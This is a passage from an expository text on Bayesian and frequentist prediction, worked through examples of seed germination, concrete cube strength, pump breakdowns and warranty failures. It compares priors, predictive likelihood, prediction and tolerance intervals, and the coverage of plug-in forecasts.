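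The uniform prior belongs to a convenient family, the beta distributions, whose densities are proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1). Lancaster University's *Week 3*, a set of lecture notes on Bayesian prediction, derives the beta-binomial for the whole family. The numbers a and b act as imaginary successes and failures added to the record, so the next seed sprouts with probability (r + a)/(N + a + b). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. Jeffreys proposed a = b = ½, which makes the prior independent of the scale used to measure the chance. The table also includes a = b = 0, which adds nothing to the record, and a = b = 10, which might suit a gardener who has sown many similar sacks and usually seen about half the seeds sprout.

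| Prior (a, b) | Next seed sprouts | None of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.0128 | 0.181 |
| Jeffreys (½, ½) | 0.682 | 0.0117 | 0.203 |
| No imaginary seeds (0, 0) | 0.700 | 0.0105 | 0.231 |
| Experienced gardener (10, 10) | 0.567 | 0.0222 | 0.073 |
| Plug-in | 0.700 | 0.0024 | 0.168 |

The three priors meant to express little knowledge give fairly similar probabilities of total failure, but their probabilities of total success range from 0.18 to 0.23. The experienced gardener's prior gives a probability of total success less than half of any of these. The prior still matters after ten trials, but if 700 seeds out of 1,000 had sprouted, the probability of no successes in five would be 0.0025 under the uniform prior and 0.0027 under the experienced gardener's, both close to the plug-in value of 0.0024.

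The third and fifth rows give the same probability for the next seed and very different ones for the next five. Leonard Savage made this point to the philosopher Karl Popper in a 1958 letter, which Stigler (2024) prints in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*. Popper had argued that subjective probability leads to a paradox. Somebody who knows nothing about a coin gives heads a probability of ½, and still gives it ½ after a million tosses with as many heads as tails, as if the tosses had made no difference. Savage replied that the difference shows in the next two tosses. After the million, the probability of two heads is ¼. Before them it is higher, and with a uniform prior it is ½ × ⅔, or ⅓. Statements about several future observations together therefore capture how much a forecaster knows, which a statement about the next observation alone does not.

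As in Geisser's lifetime example, such statements also let people judge a prior without thinking about θ. With no data (N = 0), the beta-binomial formula reduces to 1/(M + 1), so the uniform prior gives every total from 0 to M the same probability. It gives a hundred heads in a hundred tosses of an ordinary coin a probability of 1/101, which is implausibly high. The same prior is less absurd for the number of seeds that will germinate from a sack of unknown age.

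The row with no imaginary seeds makes the prediction equal to the observed frequency, but a forecaster cannot follow that rule from the start. After a single seed that sprouts, the observed frequency is 1, so she would have to be certain that every later seed will sprout. Lad and Sanfilippo (2019), in *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain*, study a more sensible version. Their beekeeper will inspect 100 hives from an apiary of several thousand for signs of swarming. If between 25 and 60 hives show them, the beekeeper will use the observed share as the probability for the next hive. Outside that range, the beekeeper will pull the probability back towards it, and will never go below 0.10 or above 0.70. These rules define a family of consistent distributions, all of which describe hives that can be inspected.

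Another way to avoid choosing a prior is to report a range of probabilities. Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, in *Nonparametric predictive comparison of proportions*, compare groups through lower and upper probabilities for the numbers of future successes, which gives a less definite answer than a single probability would.

### How a parameter comes out of a judgement about order

So far the gardener has assumed a fixed chance θ and given it a prior. De Finetti's theorem, introduced earlier for bets on coin tosses, lets her derive both just from judging the seeds exchangeable. She makes that judgement because she thinks it doesn't matter which seed goes into which pot.

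Suppose she intends to sow n seeds and is told only that k of them will sprout. Since order does not matter to her, every arrangement of the k successes is equally likely, as if she were drawing all the balls, one by one, from an urn with k white balls and n − k black ones. She then only needs to specify the probability of each total k. Every exchangeable opinion about n trials can be written as a mixture of such urns, without a parameter θ.

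Now suppose the number of seeds grows and we consider only the first five. If 70 of 100 balls are white, the chance of drawing five black balls in a row without replacement is 0.0019. If 700 of 1,000 are white, it is 0.00237. With replacement, it is 0.00243 for either urn. In a very large urn, replacement hardly matters, so the first few draws are nearly independent trials with a fixed chance of success k/n.

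Finally, let n grow without limit. The gardener's probabilities for the share k/n settle down to a distribution π on the interval from 0 to 1, and she must be certain that the share of successes will converge to some limit, which we may call θ. For any particular sequence of m results with s successes, her probability is then

P(sequence) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(m−s) dπ(θ)

A Bayesian with the prior π would use the same formula. Here the parameter is the share of successes in an endless series, and the prior, which the gardener's probabilities determine uniquely, is her opinion about what that share will be.

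The results in this scheme are dependent. If they were independent, the gardener would learn nothing about the eighth seed from seeing seven sprout. As Fortini and Petrone stress, this dependence describes how she learns, not a physical influence of one seed on another. Exchangeability likewise describes her information rather than a property of the seeds.

### An urn without a fixed chance

The theorem suggests that a statistician could leave out θ and π and write down the predictions directly. The best-known example is the Pólya urn, which starts with one white ball and one black ball. At each step, a ball is drawn at random and returned along with another of the same colour. After r white balls in N draws, the urn holds r + 1 white balls out of N + 2, so the probability that the next one is white is (r + 1)/(N + 2). This is Laplace's rule, derived without assuming a parameter or a prior.

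The draws are exchangeable even though the contents of the urn keep changing. White, white, black has probability ½ × ⅔ × ¼ = 1/12, and white, black, white has probability ½ × ⅓ × 2/4, which is also 1/12. De Finetti's theorem therefore applies, so the share of white balls converges to a limit. Before the first draw, that limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The early draws largely determine it, and it doesn't correspond to any fixed chance of white that the urn had from the start.

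*A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (Berti, Dreassi and colleagues, 2022) gives the general version, which works for any kind of observation. It starts from an initial distribution for the first observation and a positive number c. After n observations, the predictive distribution puts weight c/(n + c) on the initial distribution and weight 1/(n + c) on the value of each earlier observation. For seeds, c = 2 and an even initial distribution give Laplace's rule again. The result is stranger for the lifetimes of light bulbs, where c = 5 and 100 tested bulbs give a probability of about 95% that the next bulb will last exactly as long as one of those hundred.

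Berti and colleagues argue that such rules have an advantage because the forecaster assigns probabilities only to observable facts and need not choose a prior. They concede that choosing a good rule may be as difficult as choosing a prior. The rule is also constrained if the observations are to be exchangeable, because the order of the outcomes must not affect their joint probability. Suppose a forecaster gives the first seed a probability of ½ of sprouting, and the second a probability of 0.9 if the first has sprouted and 0.3 if it has not. Then "sprouts, fails" has probability 0.05 and "fails, sprouts" has 0.15, so the observations are not exchangeable. A rule that does make them exchangeable corresponds to exactly one prior, so a forecaster who chooses the rule implicitly chooses that prior.

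### Do observables come first?

Predictivists take the theorem to show that opinions about observable events come first and that parameters are only a shorthand for them. Zabell goes further and regards it as a solution to Hume's problem. Someone who judges past and future trials exchangeable must, to be consistent, expect future frequencies to resemble those in a long past record.

However, an opinion about an endless sequence is exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of independent trials with a fixed chance. A believer in real chances can therefore say that the gardener judges the order irrelevant because she thinks each seed in the sack has the same chance of sprouting, independently of the others. On that account, her belief in θ comes first and explains the exchangeability.

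No single series of draws can distinguish a Pólya urn from a coin whose unknown bias has a uniform prior, which seems to favour the predictivist. A second series can distinguish them, because new tosses of the same coin will converge to the same share of heads as before, while an urn emptied and restarted with two balls will converge to a different share. So the fixed chance has observable consequences beyond the first series. A predictivist can accept this and express it as a judgement about how the two series are related, again without mentioning a chance. The theorem establishes that the predictive description loses nothing, but it does not establish that the chance is unreal.

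Both sides also accept that the derivation requires a sequence that could go on for ever. Suppose a packet holds two seeds, and the gardener knows that exactly one is good. The two results are exchangeable, since the good seed is equally likely to go into either pot, but the probability that they agree is zero. For independent trials with any fixed chance θ, the probability of agreement is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least ½, so no prior on θ can reproduce her opinion. If the first seed succeeds, the second is certain to fail, whereas under Laplace's rule a success makes another success more likely.

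For a finite packet, the mixture of urns replaces the theorem, and the unknown quantity is the number of good seeds in the packet. This number is observable, which suits the predictivist. Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier found in 1799, and C. D. Broad again in 1918, that Laplace's rule still holds if every possible number of good seeds is equally likely beforehand. The probability that the next seed is good is then (r + 1)/(N + 2), however many seeds the packet holds.

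The judgement that order does not matter may also be wrong. Suppose the gardener sowed one seed a week, and the first seven sprouted and the last three failed. Most people would suspect that the seeds were ageing or the weather had turned, and would expect the next one to fail. A forecaster committed to exchangeability must still give the next seed a 0.667 probability of sprouting, the same as if the failures had been scattered among the successes. More data cannot make her take the order into account, because her probabilities for future seeds, given the past ones, are still exchangeable. She could avoid this only by giving a trend some probability from the beginning. De Finetti's argument shows what follows from exchangeability, but the gardener needs knowledge about seeds and weather to decide whether to assume it.

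Exchangeability alone also gives much less than a familiar model when the quantities are more complicated than yes or no. For light bulbs, the "parameter" in the theorem is the entire limiting distribution of lifetimes, which can have any shape. The engineer must add assumptions to reduce it to a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation.

### An answer without a prior

The predictive likelihood that Lauritzen proposed in 1974 and Hinkley in 1976, already mentioned among Geisser's modes of inference, answers Pearson's question without a prior. Its general formula, for t further successes, is

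C(N,r) × C(M,t) / C(N + M, r + t)

A value of t is plausible if it would make the recorded results unsurprising. For 7 successes in 10 and t = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the formula gives 0.019, 0.093, 0.240, 0.400, 0.440 and 0.264. Four is the best supported number, followed by three. Dividing each figure by the total, 16/11, so that they add up to one gives 0.0128, 0.064, 0.165, 0.275, 0.302 and 0.181, which are exactly the predictive probabilities with a uniform prior.

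Bayes' rule applied to the seeds themselves explains the match. The probability of t further successes, given the r observed, is

P(t | r) = P(r in the first N | r + t in all) × P(r + t in all) / P(r in the first N)

The first factor on the right is the predictive likelihood. Under a uniform prior, every total from 0 to 15 has probability 1/16 and every count in the first ten has probability 1/11, so the other two terms together contribute a factor of 11/16 for every t. A different prior would give the totals unequal probabilities and change the answer.

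A Bayesian may conclude that the non-Bayesian method works only because it contains a hidden prior. That criticism is fair when someone rescales the likelihood values and then reads them as probabilities. Hinkley did not need to do this, because he wanted a principle for choosing among prediction regions. Frequentist theory often allows several with the same coverage, and his principle was that no value left out should be more plausible than a value included. He listed the priors that would reproduce his likelihood in common models, but remarked that "if you pose a silly question, you get a silly answer".

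The match with the uniform prior depends on how the gardener planned her sowing, which weakens the argument a frequentist might make that it justifies the prior without relying on anybody's beliefs. Suppose she had decided to sow until seven seeds sprouted, which happened at the tenth seed, and now wants to know how many more she must sow to get one more success. The record is still 7 out of 10, but the predictive likelihood for this plan, rescaled, gives the next seed a probability of 0.6 of sprouting, where it was 0.667 before. The matching prior is now proportional to 1/θ², which favours small chances so heavily that its total is infinite. A Bayesian who settled on one prior in advance would give the same answer under both plans, because the plan doesn't affect whether a seed sprouts.

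The match also holds for only one definition of predictive likelihood. Fisher's earlier version compares how well the old and new results fit a single chance of success with how well they fit two separate chances. Rescaled in the same way, it gives a probability of 0.005 for no successes and 0.088 for five, instead of 0.0128 and 0.181. Hinkley rejected Fisher's version because it does not approach the true binomial probabilities even as the number of past trials grows without limit. Other definitions followed, and Bjornstad (1990) reviews the more important ones in *Predictive Likelihood*. Kuboki's *Inferential Distributions for Non-Bayesian Predictive Fit* builds a different non-Bayesian method from predictive likelihood and resampling, and this method leads to Jeffreys' prior rather than the uniform one.

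The agreement is therefore weak support for the uniform prior, but the factorisation that explains it helps the predictivist's case. All forecasters who judge the fifteen seeds exchangeable must use the same first factor, whatever their priors. They can disagree only about how probable each total is, and they can state that disagreement in terms of seedling counts and eventually settle it by counting seedlings.

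## The next measurement from a normal sample

The gardener's forecast for her seeds depended on her choice of prior or her definition of predictive likelihood. For measurements from a normal distribution, three schools of statistics give the same interval for the next measurement and disagree only about what it means.

Suppose a builder crushes ten test cubes of concrete from one mix. They break at an average pressure of 50 megapascals, with a standard deviation of 5. She wants to know how much pressure the next cube will bear. In the light-bulb example we assumed the standard deviation of single bulbs was known, but the builder has to estimate it from the same ten cubes.

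### Cancelling the mean and the standard deviation

The n cubes tested have mean strength x̄ and standard deviation s, where s² is the sum of the squared deviations from x̄ divided by n − 1. The next cube has strength y. The model assumes that all the strengths, past and future, are independent and come from one normal distribution whose mean μ and standard deviation σ are unknown.

The builder starts from the difference y − x̄. As with the light bulbs, this difference has mean zero whatever μ is, and its variance is σ²(1 + 1/n). To remove σ as well, she divides by s:

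t = (y − x̄) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

If the concrete were twice as variable, the numerator and s would both tend to double, and the distribution of the ratio would not change. The distribution of t is therefore the same for all values of μ and σ, which makes t a pivot. Models for counts have no exact pivot of this kind.

William Gosset, who worked for the Guinness brewery and published as "Student", introduced this distribution to English-speaking statisticians in 1908. Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom resembles the standard normal distribution but has heavier tails, because s is sometimes much smaller than σ by chance. With ten cubes, t lies between −2.262 and 2.262 with probability 95%, where the normal limits would be ±1.96. Solving for y gives the 95% prediction interval:

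x̄ ± 2.262 s √(1 + 1/n) = 50 ± 2.262 × 5 × 1.049 = 50 ± 11.9

So the builder predicts a strength between 38.1 and 61.9. R. A. Fisher published the formula in 1935, and Tian and colleagues trace the name "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Frank Proschan.

The plug-in interval uses the estimated mean and standard deviation as if they were the true values, which gives 50 ± 1.96 × 5, or 50 ± 9.8. It contains the next cube's measurement in only 90.6% of repetitions. Most of the shortfall from 95% comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation. Widening the interval only for uncertainty about the mean, to ±10.3, would raise coverage to 91.8%. Widening it only for uncertainty about the standard deviation, by replacing 1.96 with 2.262, would raise coverage to 94.1%.

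The confidence interval for μ is 50 ± 2.262 × 5/√10, or 50 ± 3.6. To predict the average strength of the next m cubes, the builder replaces 1 + 1/n under the square root in the prediction interval with 1/m + 1/n. The interval is then 50 ± 11.9 for one cube, ± 5.1 for the average of ten and ± 3.8 for the average of a hundred. As m grows without limit, the interval shrinks to the confidence interval, 50 ± 3.6.

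In *The Fiducial Argument in Statistical Inference*, Fisher (1935) worked out the distribution of the mean and standard deviation of a later sample, then let that sample become infinitely large to obtain distributions for μ and σ. He remarked that people using the traditional procedure wanted to know the parameters for what they implied about a later sample. Geisser made much the same point at Waterloo 35 years later.

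### Three arguments for one interval

In the frequentist derivation above, μ and σ are fixed, and the sample and the next cube vary from one repetition to another.

Fisher used the same pivot differently in his fiducial argument. Once the builder has tested her cubes, x̄ is 50 and s is 5, so y is the only unknown left in t. Fisher therefore transferred the distribution of t to y. On this argument, the next strength has a t distribution centred on 50 with scale 5 × 1.049 = 5.24, and its middle 95% runs from 38.1 to 61.9. Fisher stressed that he needed no prior and no reference to the parameters, whereas a Bayesian had to find the joint distribution of μ and σ before predicting anything.

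A Bayesian can reach the same distribution with the prior p(μ, σ) proportional to 1/σ, the usual reference prior for this model, which is flat in μ and in the logarithm of σ. Given σ, the posterior for μ is normal with mean 50 and variance σ²/10, so the next strength is normal with mean 50 and variance 1.1σ². Averaging over the posterior for σ again gives the t distribution centred on 50 with scale 5.24.

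The answers match because of a symmetry between s and σ. A frequentist treats σ as fixed and s as varying, and the ratio (n − 1)s²/σ² then has a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The ratio has the same distribution for a Bayesian with this prior, who treats s as fixed and σ as uncertain. Tian and colleagues prove that the match extends to every family of distributions that, like the normal, has one location and one scale parameter. For all these families, the 1/σ prior gives prediction intervals with exact coverage, and the predictive distribution equals a modern version of the fiducial one.

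### What has a probability of 95%

To a frequentist, the 95% is the rule's success rate over repetitions, each with a new sample of ten cubes and one further cube. *Can't Take the Fiducial Out of Fisher* (2016) quotes David Cox, who calls a confidence limit "a particular instance of a hypothetical long run of statements", a stated proportion of which will be true. A Bayesian applies the 95% to the next cube, given these ten strengths, the model and the prior.

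If the builder keeps her interval and crushes a thousand more cubes, the share that break between 38.1 and 61.9 will be close to 95% only by coincidence. It will be about 98% if μ is 50 and σ is 5, and about 88% if μ is 47 and σ is 7, and her sample is compatible with both. Once the data are in, the frequentist probability that the next cube breaks inside this particular interval is fixed but unknown, because it depends on μ and σ.

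*A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives an example from 1900, when students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber drew balls, with replacement, from an urn that held six numbered balls. They counted how often number 1 came up in each hundred draws. From the first 19 counts, Fisher's formula predicts that the twentieth will lie between 10 and 23, and it was 16. Because the contents of the urn are known, we can calculate that a count falls in this range with probability 94%, which we can't do for the concrete.

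Neyman's central argument against fiducial distributions, in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher* (1956), was that a valid probability statement about random variables usually stops being valid when observed values replace the variables. In 1935 Fisher had interpreted the fiducial distribution cautiously, as true of all samples taken together and not of samples selected for their particular x̄ and s. According to Shafer and Vovk, he seems to have believed later that a gambler who had seen the sample could not profit from betting against the 95% probability. G. K. Robinson published counterexamples to this belief in 1975.

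### Geisser's objection

In his 1975 report, Geisser derived the frequentist interval for a known standard deviation and then explained why it didn't satisfy him. The rule has a 95% probability of succeeding only until the data arrive. After that, the 95% expresses "confidence", which means only that the rule succeeds 95% of the time in the long run, but the builder wants to know about this cube. For this reason he thought frequentist prediction was a dead end, as he told Christensen and Johnson. When he taught prediction intervals, he presented them as too limited to be interesting compared with what a Bayesian can do. He also complained that methods without a prior are difficult or impossible to use when the statistician has relevant information from elsewhere.

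The objection is strongest when someone must act on a single case. Suppose the builder's contract fines her £10,000 if the next cube breaks below 40, and an insurer will cover the fine for £300. The predictive distribution gives a break below 40 a probability of 4.4%, so the expected fine is about £440 and the insurance is worth buying. The plug-in distribution gives 2.3%, for an expected fine of about £230, so she would refuse the insurance. A frequentist can say that 40 is the lower limit produced by a rule that succeeds in 95.6% of repetitions. But subtracting that rate from 100% and multiplying by the fine would treat the rule's success rate as a probability for this cube.

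Frequentists can combine their prediction limits at every confidence level into a complete distribution for the next value, and Tian and colleagues review many ways of doing so. But they point out that the result is generally not a conditional distribution of the next value given the data, and that statisticians judge it as an estimate of one. For the concrete, it happens to match the Bayesian distribution.

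Geisser's alternative is less secure than it looks in this example, because the Bayesian 95% holds only for someone who accepts the prior. The 1/σ prior gives as much weight to standard deviations between 0.001 and 0.01 megapascals as to those between 1 and 10, and its total weight is infinite, which no builder believes. If she offers bets at 19 to 1 on the interval because of this prior, Robinson's gambler can exploit her too, because her interval and odds are the same as Fisher's.

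She could use her real opinions instead. Suppose years of testing have convinced her that σ is 4, but she still has no view about the mean. Her interval is now 50 ± 8.2, almost a third shorter than before. It has 95% coverage if she is right, but if σ is 6, it contains the next cube only 81% of the time, and she would still report a probability of 95%.

### The frequentist reply

The frequentist rule succeeds in 95% of repetitions whatever μ and σ are, as long as the strengths are independent and normal. The builder, her client and a hostile inspector can all accept this figure without agreeing on a prior. The Bayesian predictive distribution needs both the normal model and a prior, so the frequentist assumes strictly less.

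Shafer and Vovk accept that confidence is weaker than probability but still find it useful for prediction, and they give a further reason. Textbooks justify the 95% by imagining many separate experiments, each with its own sample and its own future value. In practice the builder is more likely to predict repeatedly from one growing record, forecasting the eleventh cube from the first ten, the twelfth from the first eleven, and so on. These forecasts share most of their data, so one might expect an unlucky start to make a long run of them wrong.

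The forecasts succeed or fail independently of one another. Forecasts after the nth use the first n cubes only through their mean and standard deviation. Whether the nth forecast succeeded depends only on how far the nth cube lies from the mean of the previous n − 1, in units of their standard deviation. Under the normal model, this relative position is independent of the mean and standard deviation of all n cubes. The successes therefore behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Over a thousand forecasts, the builder should expect about 50 misses, with a 95% probability of between about 36 and 64. Shafer and Vovk point out that Fisher and the textbook authors had overlooked this independence.

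This version of the frequentist claim concerns a sequence of observable events, and a client can check it by counting, so a predictivist has little reason to dislike it. But it describes the sequence as a whole and does not help with a single cube. Suppose the concrete has a σ of 5. If a builder's first ten cubes have an s of 3, the interval is ±7.1, which contains the next measurement with probability 82%. If s is 7, the interval is ±16.6 and the probability is 99.8%. Both samples are unusual, but anyone with a good idea of σ could tell which kind they had. The 95% is an average over all possible samples.

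Coverage alone also doesn't show whether an interval is informative. A rule that gives an interval containing every possible strength nineteen times in twenty, and an interval entirely below zero the other time, has 95% coverage too.

### An interval for most of the cubes

A buyer of ten thousand cubes may want limits that contain nearly all of them, which the prediction interval doesn't provide. It contains 95% of the population on average over samples, but in about one sample in three it contains less, and in about one in twenty it contains less than about 83%.

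A tolerance interval is the right tool here. The scope of ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data determination of statistical tolerance intervals* defines it as an interval that includes at least a specified proportion of the population with a specified level of confidence. The builder might ask for a rule that, in 95% of samples, gives an interval that includes at least 95% of all cubes. For ten measurements, an approximate formula in NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Normal Data* gives x̄ ± 3.4s, or 50 ± 17.

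| Interval from the ten cubes | Limits | How often the rule contains the next cube |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the mean | 46.4 to 53.6 | 49% |
| Plug-in interval | 40.2 to 59.8 | 90.6% |
| Prediction interval | 38.1 to 61.9 | 95% |
| Tolerance interval (95% of cubes, 95% confidence) | 33 to 67 | 99% |

Statisticians have used these names inconsistently. Samuel Wilks derived Fisher's formula in 1941 as limits that include a given proportion of the population "on the average", and later writers called such limits a β-expectation tolerance interval. Geisser called the ordinary prediction interval a tolerance interval. Today "tolerance interval" usually implies the stronger guarantee, which widens the builder's interval by another five megapascals on each side.

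### Aitchison's comparison of whole distributions

Coverage depends only on the two ends of an interval. Aitchison's 1975 result, which the light bulbs illustrated, compares the entire plug-in and predictive distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the true density to the forecast density. Aitchison then averaged this divergence over all the samples the forecast might have been based on. This is a frequentist standard because it holds the parameter fixed and lets the data vary.

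The proof is short when σ is known. Suppose the forecast is normal, centred on x̄, with variance cσ², where the forecaster chooses c. The divergence from the true distribution is

½ [ln c + 1/c + (x̄ − μ)²/(cσ²) − 1]

Over repeated samples, (x̄ − μ)² averages σ²/n, so the average loss is

½ [ln c + (1 + 1/n)/c − 1]

The plug-in distribution has c = 1, and its loss is 1/(2n). The predictive distribution under a flat prior has c = 1 + 1/n, and its loss is ½ ln(1 + 1/n), which is always smaller because ln(1 + x) < x for every positive x. Calculus shows that c = 1 + 1/n gives the smallest possible loss. A smaller c makes the forecast overconfident, and a larger one makes it too vague. Neither loss depends on μ, so the predictive distribution does better whatever the true mean is.

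The advantage is small with ten cubes, where the losses are 0.0500 and 0.0477. Suppose an assessor used both methods to make a hundred such forecasts, each for a different mix with its own ten cubes, and compared how probable each method had made the outcomes. On average the evidence would favour the predictive distributions by odds of only about 1.3 to 1.

The gap between the two forecasts is much larger when the builder must estimate σ as well. The average loss is then 0.150 for the plug-in distribution and 0.104 for the t distribution, and the odds after a hundred mixes are about 95 to 1 in favor of the t distribution. The t distribution has the lower average loss even though it cannot be the true distribution under the model, which assumes that the strengths are normal. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, point out that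 Bayesian predictive distributions are mixtures of the model's distributions and generally do not belong to the same family.

Aitchison's result gives a frequentist a reason to use a Bayesian method without believing the prior. *Admissible predictive density estimation* goes further. It shows that, for normal data with known variance, any forecasting method that can't be improved for some values of the mean without doing worse for others is a Bayesian predictive distribution for some prior, possibly one with infinite total weight.

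### Forecasting several quantities at once

The flat prior's weakness in predicting three or more quantities came to light through an older discovery about estimation. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that, when a statistician estimates three or more normal means together, some other method always has a smaller total squared error on average than the obvious one of using each observed mean. Willard James and Stein gave an explicit example in 1961. Measure each of p observations as a distance from some target, in standard errors, and multiply all of them by

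1 − (p − 2)/(sum of the squared distances)

Suppose the builder makes five mixes, whose average strengths differ from their design strengths by 1, −0.5, 2, 0.5 and −1 standard errors. The squares sum to 6.5, so the factor is 1 − 3/6.5, or about 0.54, and each estimate moves nearly halfway back towards its design strength. Methods like this are called shrinkage.

In 2001 Fumiyasu Komaki proved the corresponding result for prediction. With three or more quantities, a prior that Stein had used gives a better predictive distribution than the flat prior, whatever the true means are. The density of Stein's prior is proportional to 1/r^(p−2), where p is the number of quantities and r is the distance of the means from the target. George and colleagues explain that this prior moves the predictive distribution's probability towards the target. The gain is largest when the true means are close to the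 target, shrinks quickly as they move away, and increases with the number of quantities.

*Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* (2006) helped turn Komaki's example into a general theory. In that theory, a prior never does worse on average than the flat prior if its density at every point is at least as large as its average over any sphere centred there. In one or two dimensions, the flat prior is the only one that satisfies this condition, because the only positive functions that do are constants. In three or more dimensions, many other priors satisfy it.

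The guarantee holds even if the five mixes have nothing in common and the design strengths are poor guesses, though shrinking toward poor guesses brings almost no gain. It covers only the total loss across the five forecasts, so the forecast for a mix that is much stronger than its design strength can get worse. A client buying only that mix may reasonably prefer the unshrunk forecast.

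## The next breakdown and the number of future failures

The builder could give an exact interval for her next cube because both unknown parameters cancelled in the pivot. Many practical forecasts have no pivot, including some that look simpler than hers.

### Waiting for the seventh breakdown

Suppose a pump has broken down six times in three years. Breakdowns happen at random at a constant but unknown rate of θ a year, so they form a Poisson process. The plant manager wants to know the time by which the next breakdown has a 95% chance of happening.

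The plug-in method estimates the rate as two a year. The probability of no breakdown for t years is then e^(−2t), which falls to 5% at t = 1.50 years. A Bayesian with a prior proportional to 1/θ, a common choice for a rate, averages e^(−θt) over the posterior distribution and finds that the wait exceeds t with probability

(3/(3 + t))⁶

This falls to 5% at t = 3(20^(1/6) − 1), or 1.94 years, almost a third longer.

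Hinkley used this kind of problem to show that a frequentist may have no exact interval. In Pearson's problem, once we know the total number of successes, their split between past and future trials does not depend on the unknown chance of success. But here, a summary of everything relevant to θ must include both the number of past breakdowns and the length of the wait. Once we know both, nothing random is left on which to base a test or a pivot.

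No interval rule can have 95% coverage at every failure rate. If a pump breaks down very rarely, say once in a million years, a three-year record will almost certainly be empty, so coverage depends on the limit the rule gives for an empty record. Coverage is close to zero if that limit is finite, because the next breakdown will almost certainly come later, and close to 100% if the rule gives no limit.

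The coverage of the approximate rules varies with the rate, as the table shows. The table includes Jeffreys' prior for a rate, which is proportional to 1/√θ.

| | Plug-in | Prior 1/θ | Jeffreys' prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit after six breakdowns, in years | 1.50 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Coverage if the rate is 0.5 a year | 91.8% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| Coverage if the rate is 1 a year | 93.0% | 96.9% | 95.7% |
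| Coverage if the rate is 2 a year | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Coverage if the rate is 5 a year | 94.5% | 95.8% | 95.4% |

The coverage of all three approaches 95% as the rate rises, because a three-year record then contains more breakdowns. Jeffreys' prior does best here, but it gives a limit of 1,197 years after a record with no breakdowns. For a pump that breaks down once in a thousand years, its coverage is only about 70%.

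The coverage also depends on the manager's plan for when to stop keeping records. Suppose she had decided to stop at the sixth breakdown, which happened to come at the end of the third year. Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox note in *Prediction and asymptotics* that, for exponential waiting times, the ratio of the next wait to the average gap between breakdowns is then a pivot. The resulting limit is again 1.94 years, and its coverage is exactly 95% at every rate. The Bayesian with the 1/θ prior gets 1.94 years under both plans.

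Hinkley also reached the formula (3/(3 + t))⁶ without a prior, as the predictive likelihood of no breakdown in the next t years. It is the chance that six breakdowns, scattered at random over 3 + t years, all fall in the first three. Treating this likelihood as the probability that the wait exceeds t gives the 1.94-year limit, but he admitted that "there is no logical case for this manipulation."

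### Too many intervals

When exact intervals exist, there are usually many to choose from. One general way to construct them is to use a hypothesis test, an idea that *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) credits to a 1975 paper by Cox and to his textbook with Hinkley. The statistician pretends that the future observation might come from a different distribution than the past data, and tests the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same. The prediction region contains every future value that the test would not reject.

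A good test is likely to detect some particular departure from the hypothesis, so the statistician has to choose which departure to test for. Hinkley's second complaint is that nothing in a prediction problem settles this choice. If the builder tests whether the mean strength has changed, she gets the interval from 38.1 to 61.9. If she tests whether the mean has fallen, she gets every strength above 40.4. If she tests whether the concrete has become less variable, the test rejects values too close to the average, so she gets every strength except those between about 49.7 and 50.3. All three regions have exactly 95% coverage, though the last is useless.

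Using a pivot doesn't remove the ambiguity, because any set of values that holds 95% of the pivot's distribution gives a valid region. Hinkley proposed predictive likelihood to resolve this, but most statisticians leave out 2.5% at each end. In *Predicting the Number of Future Events*, Tian, Meng and colleagues (2020) prefer these equal-tailed intervals even when a shorter one exists, because each end can also be used as a one-sided bound. One-sided bounds are useful when, for example, a manufacturer may lose far more by underestimating failures than by overestimating them.

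A Bayesian can also draw many 95% regions, but they all summarise one predictive distribution, and she can report that instead.

### Failures among the survivors

Tian and colleagues study a forecast that manufacturers make routinely. If r of the n units put into service have failed so far, the manufacturer predicts how many of the n − r survivors will fail by some later date.

If we knew the distribution of lifetimes, we could calculate the probability p that a unit fails by the later date, given that it has survived until now. The number of future failures would then be binomial with n − r trials and probability p. The plug-in method estimates the lifetime distribution from the failures so far and calculates p from that estimate.

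For the light bulbs, the plug-in error disappeared as the sample grew. Here it does not, because the count being predicted grows with the sample. With four times as many units, the estimate of p is typically twice as accurate, but the manufacturer applies it to four times as many survivors, so the error in the predicted count doubles. The chance variation in the count also doubles, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

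The coverage of the plug-in bounds therefore converges to the wrong value, as Tian and colleagues prove. Let v be the variance due to estimating p, divided by the variance due to chance. For a nominal 95% upper bound, the limiting coverage is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than 1.645/√(1 + v). This is 87.8% when v = 1 and 76.9% when v = 4, and it approaches 50% as v grows.

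The same problem affects simple counts. If 1,000 seeds from a sack have been sown and another 1,000 will be, v is 1, and it stays 1 with a million of each. Tian and colleagues warn in their review of prediction intervals that the plug-in method works for such counts only if the future sample is small compared with the past one.

In one of the warranty examples, 80 out of 10,000 units of Product A failed within 48 months, and management asked how many more would fail in the next 12. A Weibull distribution, a common model for lifetimes in which the risk of failure can rise or fall with age, was fitted to the data. It gave a probability p of 0.00323 that a surviving unit would fail in that period, or about 32 failures among the 9,920 survivors. The plug-in bounds are 23 and 42, each with a nominal level of 95%, so together they make a 90% interval. The corrected methods described below give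 bounds of about 20 and 47. If those are right, each plug-in bound holds only about 88% of the time.

### Repairing the plug-in method

Most corrections to plug-in prediction start from an approximate pivot, the percentile at which the actual outcome falls in the plug-in distribution. If the parameters were known exactly, this percentile would be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100. With estimated parameters, outcomes fall in the tails too often. The builder's nominal 95% upper plug-in limit for the next cube is 58.2 megapascals, but the next cube exceeds limits calculated this way about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

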